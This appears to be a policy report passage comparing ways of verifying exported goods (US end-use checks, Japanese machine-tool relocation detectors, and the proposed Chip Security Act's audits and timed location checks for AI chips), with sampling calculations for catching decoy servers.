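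1. A specialist searches shipping records, licensing records and intelligence reports for risky shipments, buyers or destinations. A supervisor approves the choice.
2. The specialist tells the foreign government, the company or both that a check is coming, and the visiting officer works with the US embassy and the host government to arrange it.
3. The officer visits, collects evidence and recommends a rating. "Favourable" means that the buyer is complying, "unfavourable" that there are signs it is not, and "unverified" that the officer could not complete the check.
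4. The specialist records the result, and a supervisor decides the final rating.
5. After a bad result, the specialist puts the companies on an internal watch list, so that their later licence applications get extra scrutiny. An unfavourable rating should also lead to an investigation. An unverified one can put the company on a public Unverified List.

Export control officers, who work from US embassies and consulates, make most of the visits. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had 11 of them, plus one analyst, in 10 locations. Agents based in the United States travelled in pairs to countries that the officers did not cover. BIS made 2,988 checks in those two years. If the officers carried out 88% of them, the share reported in the bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025, each made about 120 a year. Congress has since paid for more officers,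 so there are probably more than 11 now.

American officers have no right to enter a foreign warehouse, so end-use checks depend on advance notice, which also gives smugglers time to prepare. Prosecutors say that conspirators in the Super Micro case used that time before the December 2025 inspection to put serial-number stickers on replicas.

A host government can also delay a check. In China, BIS needs the Ministry of Commerce's cooperation to visit a company. In October 2022 BIS announced deadlines for all countries. If a host government's inaction prevents a check for 60 days, BIS begins to put the company on the Unverified List. After another 60 days on that list without a check, BIS begins to move the company to the Entity List, whose members need a licence for US goods and often cannot get one. This can punish an honest company for its government's delay, but it gives the government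 a reason to cooperate.

### How much of the trade gets a visit

End-use checks have increased as export controls have expanded. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 1,033 checks in 2013 and 1,509 in 2023, a rise of 46% (*Export Controls*, 2025). Licence applications rose by 53% over the same period. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and that its workload figures left out how long each check takes and how many people it needs.

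The bureau's checks in fiscal 2025 spanned 73 countries and numbered 1,840. Only 54 took place before BIS decided on a licence, and the other 1,786 came after the goods had left American control. BIS handled about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025, so it visited a buyer beforehand for roughly one application in 560.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) gives the coverage for China and Hong Kong. The last column below divides the number of exports by the number of post-shipment verifications that BIS approved:

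| Fiscal year | Exports | Verifications approved | Exports per verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | about 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | about 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | about 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | about 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | about 10,300 |
| All five years | 9,349,553 | 642 | about 14,600 |

Approvals almost quadrupled in fiscal 2023, which began in October 2022, the month BIS introduced its deadlines. The deadlines may well have helped, but BIS also tightened its chip controls that month and had more reason to carry out checks. The auditors do not explain the rise or report how often Chinese authorities delayed a visit.

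BIS objected to comparisons of this kind in its reply to the Russia audit because most American exports fall outside its authority and others, such as farm goods, pose no security risk. The objection is fair, and the share of controlled goods that get a visit must be higher than the table implies, but neither audit gives that share. One visit can also cover a whole warehouse, and a single AI server costs far more than most exports.

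The inspector general asked BIS to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS refused, saying a fixed number would push staff to rush visits to meet it. The auditors replied that BIS already sets itself annual targets. Rushed visits are the most likely to miss a decoy, but without an estimate of how many checks are needed, nobody can say whether 1,840 a year are too few.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) put the defence-related part of its budget at $239 million, about double the 2024 level. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the administration has requested $450 million for the whole agency in fiscal 2027, but they doubt that even this would close the gap.

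### Checks that failed and diversions that investigators proved

Of the 642 verifications for China and Hong Kong, 99 were still open in the agency's case system months or years later, and nobody had carried out 23 of those 99. The 23 covered goods worth $1.75 million, less than eight servers would cost at the average price in the failed Thai order. Managers learned of the problem from the auditors. The case system cannot remind staff about overdue checks, so supervisors had to open each record by hand.

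The missing checks reflect on BIS rather than the buyers, and all 23 shipments may have gone where they should. In 13 of the other 76 open cases, though, the check had produced a bad result and BIS had failed to add the Chinese companies to its watch list, so they could have applied for more American goods without the extra scrutiny.

Results are public for one large group of checks, the 676 that related mainly to Russia or Belarus:

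| Fiscal year | Checks | Favourable | Unfavourable | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 174 | 82% | 1% | 17% |
| 2023 | 502 | 80% | 7% | 13% |
| Both years | 676 | 80% | 6% | 14% |

BIS cited the bad results, "almost 20 percent" of the total, as a sign that its checks work, but about seven in ten of those were unverified rather than unfavourable. An officer may fail to complete a check because the company refuses to cooperate or has no office at its address. Both are good reasons for suspicion, especially when smugglers use shell companies, but neither shows where the goods are.

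Even an unfavourable rating records only signs of a violation, and the investigation needed to prove one generally takes four to five years. BIS opened 290 cases relating to Russia or Belarus in the same two years and had closed seven by the time of the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's audit. The auditors dropped their plan to assess prosecutions because too few cases were finished.

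The percentages also can't be used to estimate how much diversion takes place. BIS specialists choose shipments that look risky, so the share of bad results should be higher than in the trade as a whole. The eight specialists the auditors interviewed also chose shipments in different ways. One searched a year of transactions, and another searched five years. Most did not mention using the agency's own guide to priorities, and one was not familiar with it.

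A check fooled by a decoy would count as favourable. Supervisors could catch some of these mistakes by looking at the officer's photographs and shipping papers, but for 111 of the 157 checks audited, specialists had not put the supporting records in the case system. Documents for 79 of them were later found. For seven, even the officer's report of the visit could not be found. Supervisors were therefore often approving ratings based on a summary. The auditors found no fraud, but a supervisor who sees only a summary is a weak safeguard against a dishonest insider.

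BIS also followed up inconsistently. It opened no investigation after seven of the 38 unfavourable checks. It left 15 of the 94 unverified companies off the watch list and took more than a year to add 23 others. One company ignored the request for a visit and turned out to have no location in Hong Kong, where the goods had supposedly gone. The officer recommended the company for the public Unverified List, but nobody nominated it. BIS blamed staff turnover for this, and a heavy workload after the invasion of Ukraine for other lapses.

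The auditors concluded that BIS has "no real ability to measure" how much its checks improve compliance. Rechecking a random sample of buyers would help, but officers would spend time on cases that are probably innocent.

### Arms exports and weapons for Ukraine

The State Department runs a similar programme, Blue Lantern, for exports of American arms. Its staff check foreign buyers before State issues a licence, between licence and shipment, and after delivery. More than a third of the cases it closed in fiscal 2024 were unfavourable, according to *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The share fell to just under a third the next year, according to the firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*.

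Those shares are several times the 6% of unfavourable ratings in the Russian checks, but they don't show that arms buyers cheat more often. State also picks its cases for risk, and an agency that chooses suspicious cases more carefully will get more bad results from the same trade. The agencies may also define "unfavourable" differently. The fall between 2024 and 2025 could likewise reflect better behaviour by buyers or a different choice of cases.

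The Defense Department has a stricter rule for sensitive portable weapons such as Javelin and Stinger missiles, requiring an inventory of every serial number instead of visits to a few buyers. In January 2024 the department's inspector general reported that inventories were overdue for about $1 billion of the $1.7 billion of such weapons designated for Ukraine, or 59%, as of June 2023. The evaluation did not examine whether anyone had diverted the weapons, so the 59% reflects only late inventories in a country at war.

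The Ukrainian figures show a risk in any plan to inventory all exported chips. When more than half of the counts are late, investigators cannot tell the few missing items from the many that nobody has checked yet, which weakens the advantage of counting every item over sampling. Data centres are easier to visit than a front line, but there are many more chips than missiles.

### Machine tools that stop when moved

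In Japan, exporters of controlled machine tools need a licence from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). The German-Japanese manufacturer DMG Mori says in *Export Control* that its staff investigate each customer through documents and visits, apply for the licence and make a final check before shipping. The company says it now follows similar procedures for machines it makes in the United States, Europe, China and India.

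The buyer also signs an assurance, and the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association's *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024) reproduces several versions. In those printed in full, the buyer promises not to use the machine to make weapons of mass destruction and not to re-export it without prior consent. Some buyers sign a newer certificate addressed to the ministry. According to a companion guide from the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association (2024), the promises last until the owner sells or scraps the machine. An owner who breaks them may lose service even on other machines it has used properly.

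Relocation detectors back up these promises. The Japanese maker Mazak began fitting them to all its new machines to prevent resale to prohibited buyers, according to American Machinist's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance*. Each time someone moves a machine, the owner must get a new code from Mazak to restart it.

DMG Mori also requires a site visit before a machine can run. Its export control staff first register the GPS position of the planned site and the name of the employee who will go there. On arrival, the employee takes a new GPS reading and confirms that it matches the registered position. The device is meant to guard against unauthorized sales and against bankruptcies, after which a customer's equipment may pass to people the maker has never vetted.

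Under an end-use check, exported goods keep working until an officer finds a problem, whereas a machine tool that detects being moved stays idle until its owner satisfies the maker. The maker doesn't have to find the machine or even know that it has moved.

Honest owners sometimes have to move their machines. The builders' association asks them to contact the supplier first, or the manufacturer if they cannot reach the supplier. Its list of reasons to call includes mergers, bankruptcy, scrapping a machine, a government order to relocate and evacuation from a disaster. The guide also reproduces a notice warning that a detector may stop a machine after strong vibration. Some owners may therefore lose production to a false alarm until the maker responds. The makers do not seem to publish how often this happens.

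In 2021 the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association and CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises on export controls, asked METI for a softer rule. Their request, *移設検知装置のインセンティブに関する要望* (on incentives for relocation detectors), proposed that an unauthorized move should not count as a breach of the buyer's assurance if the detector had locked the machine. The exporter would send photographs of the whole machine, the detector's status and the serial number, then apply for consent in the usual way. It is unclear whether METI agreed.

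The proposal makes sense because it gives owners a reason to accept the device and report a mistake. But photographs show the machine's condition only at the moment they were taken, and an owner who moved the machine on purpose could claim it was an oversight.

DMG Mori (2024) wrote that it refuses to deliver a machine if the customer will not accept the detector, and that this led to cancellations worth about 8 billion yen (more than $50 million) in fiscal 2023 alone. The company has fitted the detectors to machines made in Japan since 2006 and to machines from all its factories since 2023. The customers who cancelled may have objected for commercial reasons unrelated to smuggling.

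### What investigators found in Russia and China

Western and Japanese machine tools are common in Russian arms factories. By late April 2026, a public database kept by Ukraine's military intelligence agency listed 1,635 machine tools from 444 foreign manufacturers at 218 Russian plants, according to the Business & Human Rights Centre's *Ukrainian Govt exposes foreign technology fuelling Russia's war*. The centre, which tracks companies' conduct, wrote to 425 of the manufacturers and heard from 40. The most common reply was that the company had suspended or stopped trade with Russia after the 2022 invasion, and several said their equipment had arrived before the invasion.

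Those replies affect how to interpret the total, because a lathe that a factory bought legally in 2015 is no evidence that a later control failed. The database also includes makers that have never fitted a relocation detector. The Ukrainian government now recommends GPS trackers, remote shutdown and inspections where the machines are installed.

The most specific finding is about machines from the Japanese maker Tsugami. In *Japan says Russian military obtained banned machine tools via Chinese firms*, Prots (2025) reported that, according to Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, a METI investigation had found that more than 300 of them went missing after being sold to seven Chinese companies. Investigators had traced about 30, roughly a tenth, to Russia, and Vlasiuk expected the rest to turn up there.

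Japan ordered Tsugami to end its contracts with the intermediaries and stop supporting the machines in Russia, because the machines could not be disabled remotely. It is unclear whether they had relocation detectors. They could have had them without a remote switch, since a detector works inside the machine and needs no remote command.

Customs data suggest a larger trade. The Insider's *Yen don't stink* cites Russian records showing that imports of Tsugami machines and parts rose from $2.5 million in 2021 to $62 million in 2024, mostly through China. Only four of the 206 shipments in 2024 were marked as used. METI told The Insider that Japan does not export such equipment directly to Russia and that it was trying to identify companies in other countries that help evade sanctions. METI also noted that Tsugami manufactures in China. Tsugami did not reply to The Insider.

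*“Lost” Machines* (2025), a report by the Ukrainian think tank StateWatch, describes how researchers posed as buyers for a Russian radar manufacturer and wrote to a Chinese distributor. The distributor said it could not supply machines made in Japan but offered any model from Tsugami's Chinese subsidiary, without asking for any information about the buyer. A single exchange cannot establish a pattern, but this one fits the customs data. Japanese licensing covers machines that leave Japan, and local sales by a factory in China need not go through it.

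The shipped machines were also nearly all new. A detector that only registers moves after installation would do little for a machine still in a dealer's warehouse. DMG Mori's procedure would be more useful there, because the machine cannot run until an employee has cleared its first site.

DMG Mori said in 2024 that former employees in Russia had sold 122 machines made at its plant there without management's knowledge. *International sponsors of war*, by Ukraine's anti-corruption agency (NACP), reports that two of the company's machines reached a sanctioned Russian defence supplier in July 2022, after the company said it had stopped supplying Russia. According to Agentstvo's *Russian military-industrial complex continued receiving German machine tools*, DMG Mori said in spring 2023 that its machines had been stolen and that it was developing a way to track and disable them remotely. Russia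 expropriated the plant in February 2024.

The company says it is certain that the 122 sales broke no laws or sanctions. In a second letter, DMG Mori (2024) denied any part in illegal exports but accepted that third parties might have delivered its machines to Russia unlawfully. The 122 machines probably had no detectors, because the company did not extend them to all its factories outside Japan until 2023. The sales are therefore better evidence about insiders than about the detectors, since the sellers had worked for the maker, which would have had to clear a locked machine.

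Reporters for the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reviewed more than 900 bidding and contract documents from China's main nuclear weapons laboratory. They found that the laboratory had bought many Western machine tools since 2022, according to *Western machine tools evade sanctions to fuel China’s nuclear program*, the Online Journalism Awards' summary of the project. They also identified one of its technicians operating an advanced Japanese machine in state media footage. The trades appear to have been legal for the manufacturers.

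Japan's government later put the laboratory on its list of organizations that may be involved in weapons of mass destruction, as the Daily Mirror's *Japan adds Chinese nuclear weapons lab and others to WMD concern list* reported. Exporters now need the minister's approval to sell to it unless the goods clearly will not be used for such weapons. The listing helps only if the exporter knows who the real buyer is.

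These findings do not give a failure rate for relocation detectors. Calculating one requires knowing how many machines have a detector, how many of those their owners moved without permission, and how many of the moved machines worked again. The makers know the first figure but have not published it, and they would learn of an unauthorized move only if the owner called or an investigator found the machine. The cases in Russia and China show that export controls on machine tools fail regularly, but no public report establishes that a machine with a working detector was moved and then put back into use without the maker's consent. This is only weak evidence that the detectors work, because few investigators can get inside a Russian arms factory to check.

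### How the two methods handle fraud and early resale

| Problem | End-use check | Relocation detector |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | Weak if the officer only reads serial numbers | A new label does not unlock the machine |
| Decoys | Depends on whether the officer tests the equipment | A decoy at the old site does not unlock the machine |
| Insider collusion | A supervisor often sees only a summary of the visit | Depends on the staff who clear machines |
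| Sale by a dealer before installation | May come too late | Helps only if the machine stays locked until its first clearance |

Officers can make relabelling and decoys harder without new technology. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that officers test whether the equipment works and check the labels for tampering. They also want companies to submit their representatives' names and credentials before the visit. They say one of the Super Micro defendants posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the December inspection. These precautions would cost little, but an officer needs to know which serial numbers to expect. BIS specialists try to get invoices, licences and photographs from exporters before a visit, but exporters do not always have to provide them.

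The risk from insiders differs between the two methods. An end-use check involves at least two government employees, the officer and a specialist, neither of whom works for the seller. With detectors, the maker both sells the machine and decides whether to clear it, so a dishonest sales office would have a motive and the means to clear a machine improperly. DMG Mori reduces this risk by having one employee register the site and another confirm it in person, and by letting its export control department veto sales, but both employees still work for the company. Under proposals for accredited outside auditors of AI chips, people outside the company would decide on clearance.

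With a similar lock, an AI chip would not run anywhere until someone cleared it, so the reason it had failed to answer a timed check would matter less. But DMG Mori can send an employee to each site because it knows where its machines are going, and chip designers often don't know where their chips are going. Someone would have to make the visits, and locking a data centre by mistake would cost its owner far more than locking a lathe by mistake.

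## The Chip Security Act and the choice between inspections and timed replies

The Chip Security Act, which Congress may soon pass, would make the Commerce Department require some way of confirming that exported AI chips have not gone to countries such as China. It would not require a lock of the kind that machine tool makers can choose to fit. The bill leaves open whether people should visit the chips or trusted servers should time the chips' replies, so Commerce would have to choose.

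### What the bill would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) sets out the bill's content most clearly. Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who is the bill's lead sponsor, offered it in June as an addition to the annual defence bill. The amendment covers chips and servers in the export-control categories for advanced AI hardware if their makers designed or marketed them for data centres. It excludes ordinary processors, network switches and anything inside the United States. It also seems to exclude consumer graphics cards, although O'Gara and colleagues cited reports of assembly lines rebuilding such cards for AI data centres.

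Companies that only manufacture chips designed by other firms are also exempt. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies. The bill would do little to prevent purchases of this kind.

Within a year of the bill becoming law, any covered product that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country would need a "chip security mechanism". The mechanism has to allow "reliable verification" of whether the product has gone illegally to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or to another country that Commerce names. Chips already abroad seem to come under the rule only when they next change hands. The bill lists four kinds of mechanism:

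1. Periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination.
2. Periodic signed statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a company with its headquarters in the United States, its subsidiary, or another body that Commerce considers reliable. The American company has to keep continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.
3. Ping-based location verification with a trusted landmark server.
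4. Any other method that Commerce decides can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The bill's "attestations" are signed promises by a company, not cryptographic proofs from a chip. They would suit a large American cloud company that runs its own data centres abroad. A foreign buyer like Company-1 in the Super Micro case could use them only if Commerce judged that buyer reliable.

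Commerce could require different mechanisms for different regions or companies, depending on the risk of diversion. The last column below assumes that the bill becomes law at the end of December 2026.

| Time after enactment | Step | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the mechanisms Commerce plans to propose | July 2027 |
| 270 days | Proposed regulations | September 2027 |
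| 1 year | Final rule | December 2027 |
| 2 years, then yearly for three years | Assessments of stronger mechanisms | First in December 2028 |
| Up to 2 years after an assessment | Commerce may require the stronger mechanisms | December 2030 for the first |

The first deadline that affects smugglers is the one for the final rule. If smuggling continued at the average rate Epoch AI estimated for 2024 and 2025, about 233,000 more chips would reach China in the year before that deadline.

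The final rule may require companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is not in a prohibited country. Companies would first get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. They might also have to report evidence of tampering. Commerce could verify a chip's location itself, keep a record of where each chip is and who uses it, and demand the necessary information from anyone who designs, sells or ships the chips.

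Most of these powers are optional. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, argues that the record of locations and users should be compulsory. That seems right, because a check cannot show that a chip is in the wrong place unless there is a record of where it should be.

The bill does not direct Commerce to require anything that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a set area). It also does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. The plan therefore does not include locks like those on machine tools or enclosures that erase a chip's keys.

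Supporters overstate this clause. The advocacy group CAIS Action Fund writes in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause only prevents anyone from reading the bill as requiring them. It does not ban them, and another clause preserves Commerce's existing powers over exports.

### How the text loosened

Huizenga introduced the bill in May 2025 with Illinois Democrat Bill Foster as co-lead. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, lists six original cosponsors from both parties and a Senate companion bill from Arkansas Republican Tom Cotton.

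The first version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), was shorter and stricter. It required location verification outright and did not mention audits. By July, a draft substitute published by the House listed periodic on-site audits among the acceptable mechanisms. In late August, Huizenga prepared the House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), apparently to attach the act to that year's defence bill.

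The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously on March 26, 2026. The table compares the version as introduced, the committee's version as Rehman quotes it, and the June amendment:

| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What exported chips need | Mechanisms that implement location verification | A mechanism for reliable verification, as far as practicable | The same, as far as Commerce's own recommendations go |
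| Deadline | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| Reports of suspected diversion to BIS | Compulsory for licence holders | Compulsory under the final rule | Optional under the final rule |
| Stronger mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Compulsory | Optional | Optional |

Each revision gave Commerce more discretion. Under the June version, a reluctant department could recommend something weak and then require nothing more. Rehman assumes that pressure from the chip industry extended the deadlines, which is plausible but unproven. The original text also required Commerce to study ways of changing how smuggled chips work, which was the closest it came to a kill switch, but that instruction was later removed. Avellar and Grunewald's August 2026 study still quotes the stricter 2025 wording.

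The House passed its defence bill on July 22, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). It is unclear whether the bill included Huizenga's amendment, but the Chip Security Act came up again in negotiations over the final defence package. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills on December 3.

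Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that leaders of both chambers had already agreed to include the measures and that Scott's approval was the last they needed. The other two bills would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Negotiators had not released the final text by December 4. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures seem likely to pass. The final contents of the Chip Security Act are less certain. Faisal describes it as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring. If companies could comply with inventory records alone, the check would be much weaker than if their chips had to reply to a landmark.

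### The arguments over the bill

Supporters mainly argue that BIS now depends heavily on what buyers and sellers tell it. FDD Action thinks the bill would strengthen export controls and make it harder for China to obtain advanced chips. AI Frontiers adds that a location check can be useful without being fully secure, because it could warn BIS early that something is wrong, so that investigators act sooner and smugglers run a higher risk. The timing in the Company-1 case supports this argument. Prosecutors say the servers had been gone for months by the time auditors reached the company's warehouses.

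Supporters also say the bill would impose only a light burden. CAIS Action Fund points out that it does not require any one technology, that audits would suit data centres cut off from the internet, and that companies rather than the government would prove where their chips are. Honest buyers might also benefit, since under the June text Commerce would recommend whether countries could receive chips on easier terms if the chips carry these mechanisms.

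The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Timed replies can fairly be called untested, since nobody has published a large trial of them against people trying to defeat them. A rule covering every exported data-centre chip would be a very large first test, and honest owners would have to deal with the false alarms. The bill provides for a year of consultation and a report to Congress before the final rule, but it does not require a trial.

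The claim that the measures are infeasible is harder to defend. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) recounts a November 2026 MIT Technology Review interview with Foster, the bill's Democratic co-lead. Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could implement the measures, and he described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

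This account is one lawmaker's memory of private talks about his own bill, but it fits Nvidia's decision later that month to require its Fleet Intelligence software at newer cloud companies abroad. Since Nvidia requires this of its own customers, it can hardly argue that the basic technique is impossible, though it could still argue that the technique will not work well against someone who is trying to cheat.

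Other critics worry about trust. Nvidia, whose slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware.", fears that foreign customers will not want hardware that reports to Washington. China's summons to Nvidia over the H20 chip shows that the suspicion is real. DMG Mori's cancelled orders also suggest that tracking reduces sales, although its detector stops a machine from working, which a timed check does not do to a chip.

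The bill addresses the risk to sales. Commerce would have to assess every year how competitive foreign AI chips are. It could waive the requirements if it found that they placed an "undue burden" on American companies, that they conflicted with national security, and that its other powers had not dealt with the competition from foreign chips. Congress would get 30 days' notice and the supporting figures. These conditions are strict, so a waiver would probably be rare.

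The privacy objection applies more to inspections than to timed replies. A timed reply reveals roughly where a chip is, whereas an inspector walks through the data centre and reads its inventory. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as "invasive" and timed replies as "not invasive". The June text directs Commerce to plan for countries whose laws require data to stay within their borders, and to prioritise confidentiality when it designs stronger mechanisms.

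The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expects the effect on public finances to be small. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031, for ten more BIS employees at an average of $240,000 a year. CBO also expects BIS to deny more export licences, which supports the industry's worry about lost sales, though it gives no number. It estimates that the bill's private-sector mandate would cost less than $214 million a year, but that covers only companies that have to supply information without needing a licence. Federal accounting rules exclude conditions attached to an export licence, so the estimate leaves out most of what chip companies would spend on the mechanisms.

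### Inspection methods and decoys

Avellar and Grunewald compare methods that regulators could use within about a year:

| Method | Their rating for effectiveness | What it does about decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Site visit | High | Inspectors can switch servers on and examine labels |
| Live video from fixed cameras | Medium | Cameras may record a swap, but someone could fake the feed |
| Live video directed by an auditor | Medium | The auditor chooses which racks staff open, but cannot touch anything |
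| Random return of named chips | High | Trained staff examine the chip itself |
| Timed replies | High | A replica that does not work cannot reply |

For a *site visit*, the company first sends its export licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and its shipping records. Inspectors then check a random sample of chips against the list and take photographs stamped with the time and place. Avellar and Grunewald add that a visit can be useful even without a list, because an inspector may find that the building is too small to hold all the chips the company has bought.

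Fixed cameras would be cheaper than repeated visits. Each would have a cryptographic identity, so the auditor could tell which camera took the pictures, and each would be in view of another. Avellar and Grunewald consider AI-generated video a significant threat and suggest adding laser scanners that detect movement around the servers. The cameras built for nuclear inspectors are not for sale. The researchers found a commercial model with the right kind of identity certificate, but could not confirm that it also records the time and place.

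In an *auditor-directed walkthrough*, an employee carries the camera and the auditor gives unpredictable instructions, such as to hold up a code or open a particular server. This protects better against recorded video than against a good decoy. The auditor can see that a server is there, and perhaps that its lights are on, but must rely on the company's staff and screens for anything more.

*Random return requests* move the inspection away from the owner's premises. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips by an established courier to an American embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff would examine the chips and send them back, and BIS could lend replacements in the meantime. The method could also cover chips still in boxes, which cannot reply to a timed check. Avellar and Grunewald warn that staff would need secure storage and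 training to recognize replicas and switched serial numbers. They suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

In all these inspections, inspectors check the places where the owner has said the chips are. Avellar and Grunewald note that the International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme before the 1990s partly because it relied on visits to declared sites. The agency later began to consider all the information it had about a country. For chips, the equivalent would be to combine visits with trade records and intelligence.

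The bill calls for "periodic" audits, but Rehman objects that these need not be surprise visits. An owner who knows the date can move incriminating items before the auditors arrive, which is why nuclear inspectors also visit at short notice.

The objection is a sound reading of the text, but the word does not stop Commerce from requiring surprise visits in its regulations. Access is the harder problem, since American officers have no right to enter a foreign warehouse. Sellers could require customers to accept unannounced audits in their sales contracts, as machine-tool makers already do with conditions on moving a machine. Surprise visits would also make an elaborate staging harder to prepare, but they would not help an inspector who cannot recognize a decoy already in place.

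### How many servers to check

An inspector does not need to examine every server to find out that some are decoys. The chance of catching at least one is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p × s)ⁿ

Here p is the share of servers that are decoys, s is the chance that the inspector recognizes a decoy when examining one, and n is the number of servers in the sample. Each sampled server has a p × s chance of being exposed as a decoy, so the chance of finding no decoys in the whole sample is (1 − p × s)^n.

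If 5% of the servers are decoys and the inspector always recognizes one, 59 checks give a 95% chance of catching at least one. The next table gives the number of checks needed for the same 95% chance under other assumptions:

| Share of servers that are decoys | Always recognized (s = 1) | Recognized half the time (s = 0.5) | Recognized one time in ten (s = 0.1) | Never recognized (s = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
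| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 | No sample is large enough |
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 598 | No sample is large enough |
| 20% | 14 | 29 | 149 | No sample is large enough |
| 50% | 5 | 11 | 59 | No sample is large enough |

The last column covers the case where someone has moved genuine stickers onto replicas and the inspector reads only the serial numbers. Checking ten thousand labels would be no better at detecting the replicas than checking ten.

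Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that there were thousands of dummy servers. If even half of the servers an auditor could see were dummies, switching on five chosen at random would have had a 97% chance of exposing at least one. Sample size was therefore probably not the problem. The outcome depended on whether the auditors chose the servers themselves, what they did with each one, and whose interests they served.

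An inspector needs about 59 checks whether a warehouse holds 2,000 servers or 20,000. A small site needs fewer if the inspector never checks the same server twice. For example, 45 checks are enough for 100 servers that include five decoys. If testing a server took ten minutes, 59 checks would take almost ten hours, which is long but possible for one visit.

The formula generously assumes that every check is independent, but an inspector tends to make the same mistake throughout a visit. Suppose that half of all inspectors switch the servers on and always recognize a decoy, while the other half only read labels and never do. The average s is then 0.5, and the formula gives a 78% chance of catching a decoy with 59 checks. The true chance is 48%, because half of the visits will fail however long they last. Training every inspector to do the same simple test would therefore help more than lengthening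 the visits.

The formula also assumes that the inspector visits the dishonest site. If BIS visited a random quarter of all sites each year, the 95% chance of detecting a dishonest site would fall to about 24% for that year.

Random returns avoid this problem, because BIS can draw serial numbers from every site at once. If smugglers have diverted 2% of all exported chips, requesting 149 at random gives a 95% chance of including at least one diverted chip. Avellar and Grunewald argue that this would add little work for data centres, which already replace about 0.45% of such chips a year because of faults. That is true only for a large fleet. In a fleet of a million chips, 149 returns would add about 3% to the 4,500 ordinary replacements, but in a fleet of 10,000 they would be more than three times the usual 45.

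### Corrupt auditors and a small agency

A dishonest auditor puts a ceiling on the result that no sample can raise. If c is the chance that the auditor is corrupt and will report nothing, the chance of catching a decoy becomes:

chance = (1 − c) × [1 − (1 − p × s)ⁿ]

With 5% decoys, an honest auditor who always recognizes them, and a 10% risk of corruption, the results are:

| Arrangement | Chance of exposing a decoy |
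|---|---|
| One auditor who is certainly honest, 59 checks | 95% |
| One auditor with a 10% risk of corruption, 59 checks | 86% |
| The same auditor, 118 checks | 90% |
| Two auditors with the same risk, 59 checks each | 98% |

Doubling one auditor's sample raises the chance by only four percentage points, but giving the extra checks to a second auditor raises it by twelve. This gain depends on the auditors being independent, and the second might add nothing if the same person chose both or the buyer could pay both. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor, which would make c close to 1 for that audit. The first safeguard is to stop people under suspicion from choosing their own auditors.

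The bill does not specify who would conduct its periodic audits. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could do them itself, or leave them to the exporting company or an independent auditor accredited by BIS. They favour relying on the private sector because BIS has a relatively small budget and outdated technology. But a seller that audits its own customers may lose money if it finds a problem. Accredited auditors would have more reason to be careful, since BIS could withdraw their accreditation. No such accreditation system exists yet for chip exports, and someone would have to set it up and oversee the auditors.

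CBO expects ten extra employees, who would write regulations, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Its estimate does not list inspections or the investigation of failed checks among their tasks. If weekly checks on a million chips produced alerts at the rate the European medicine system has now reached, each of the ten would have 80 cases a week, even if they did nothing else. Commerce could leave most of that work to the companies, but the companies would then decide which failures BIS heard about.

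### The Georgetown comparison

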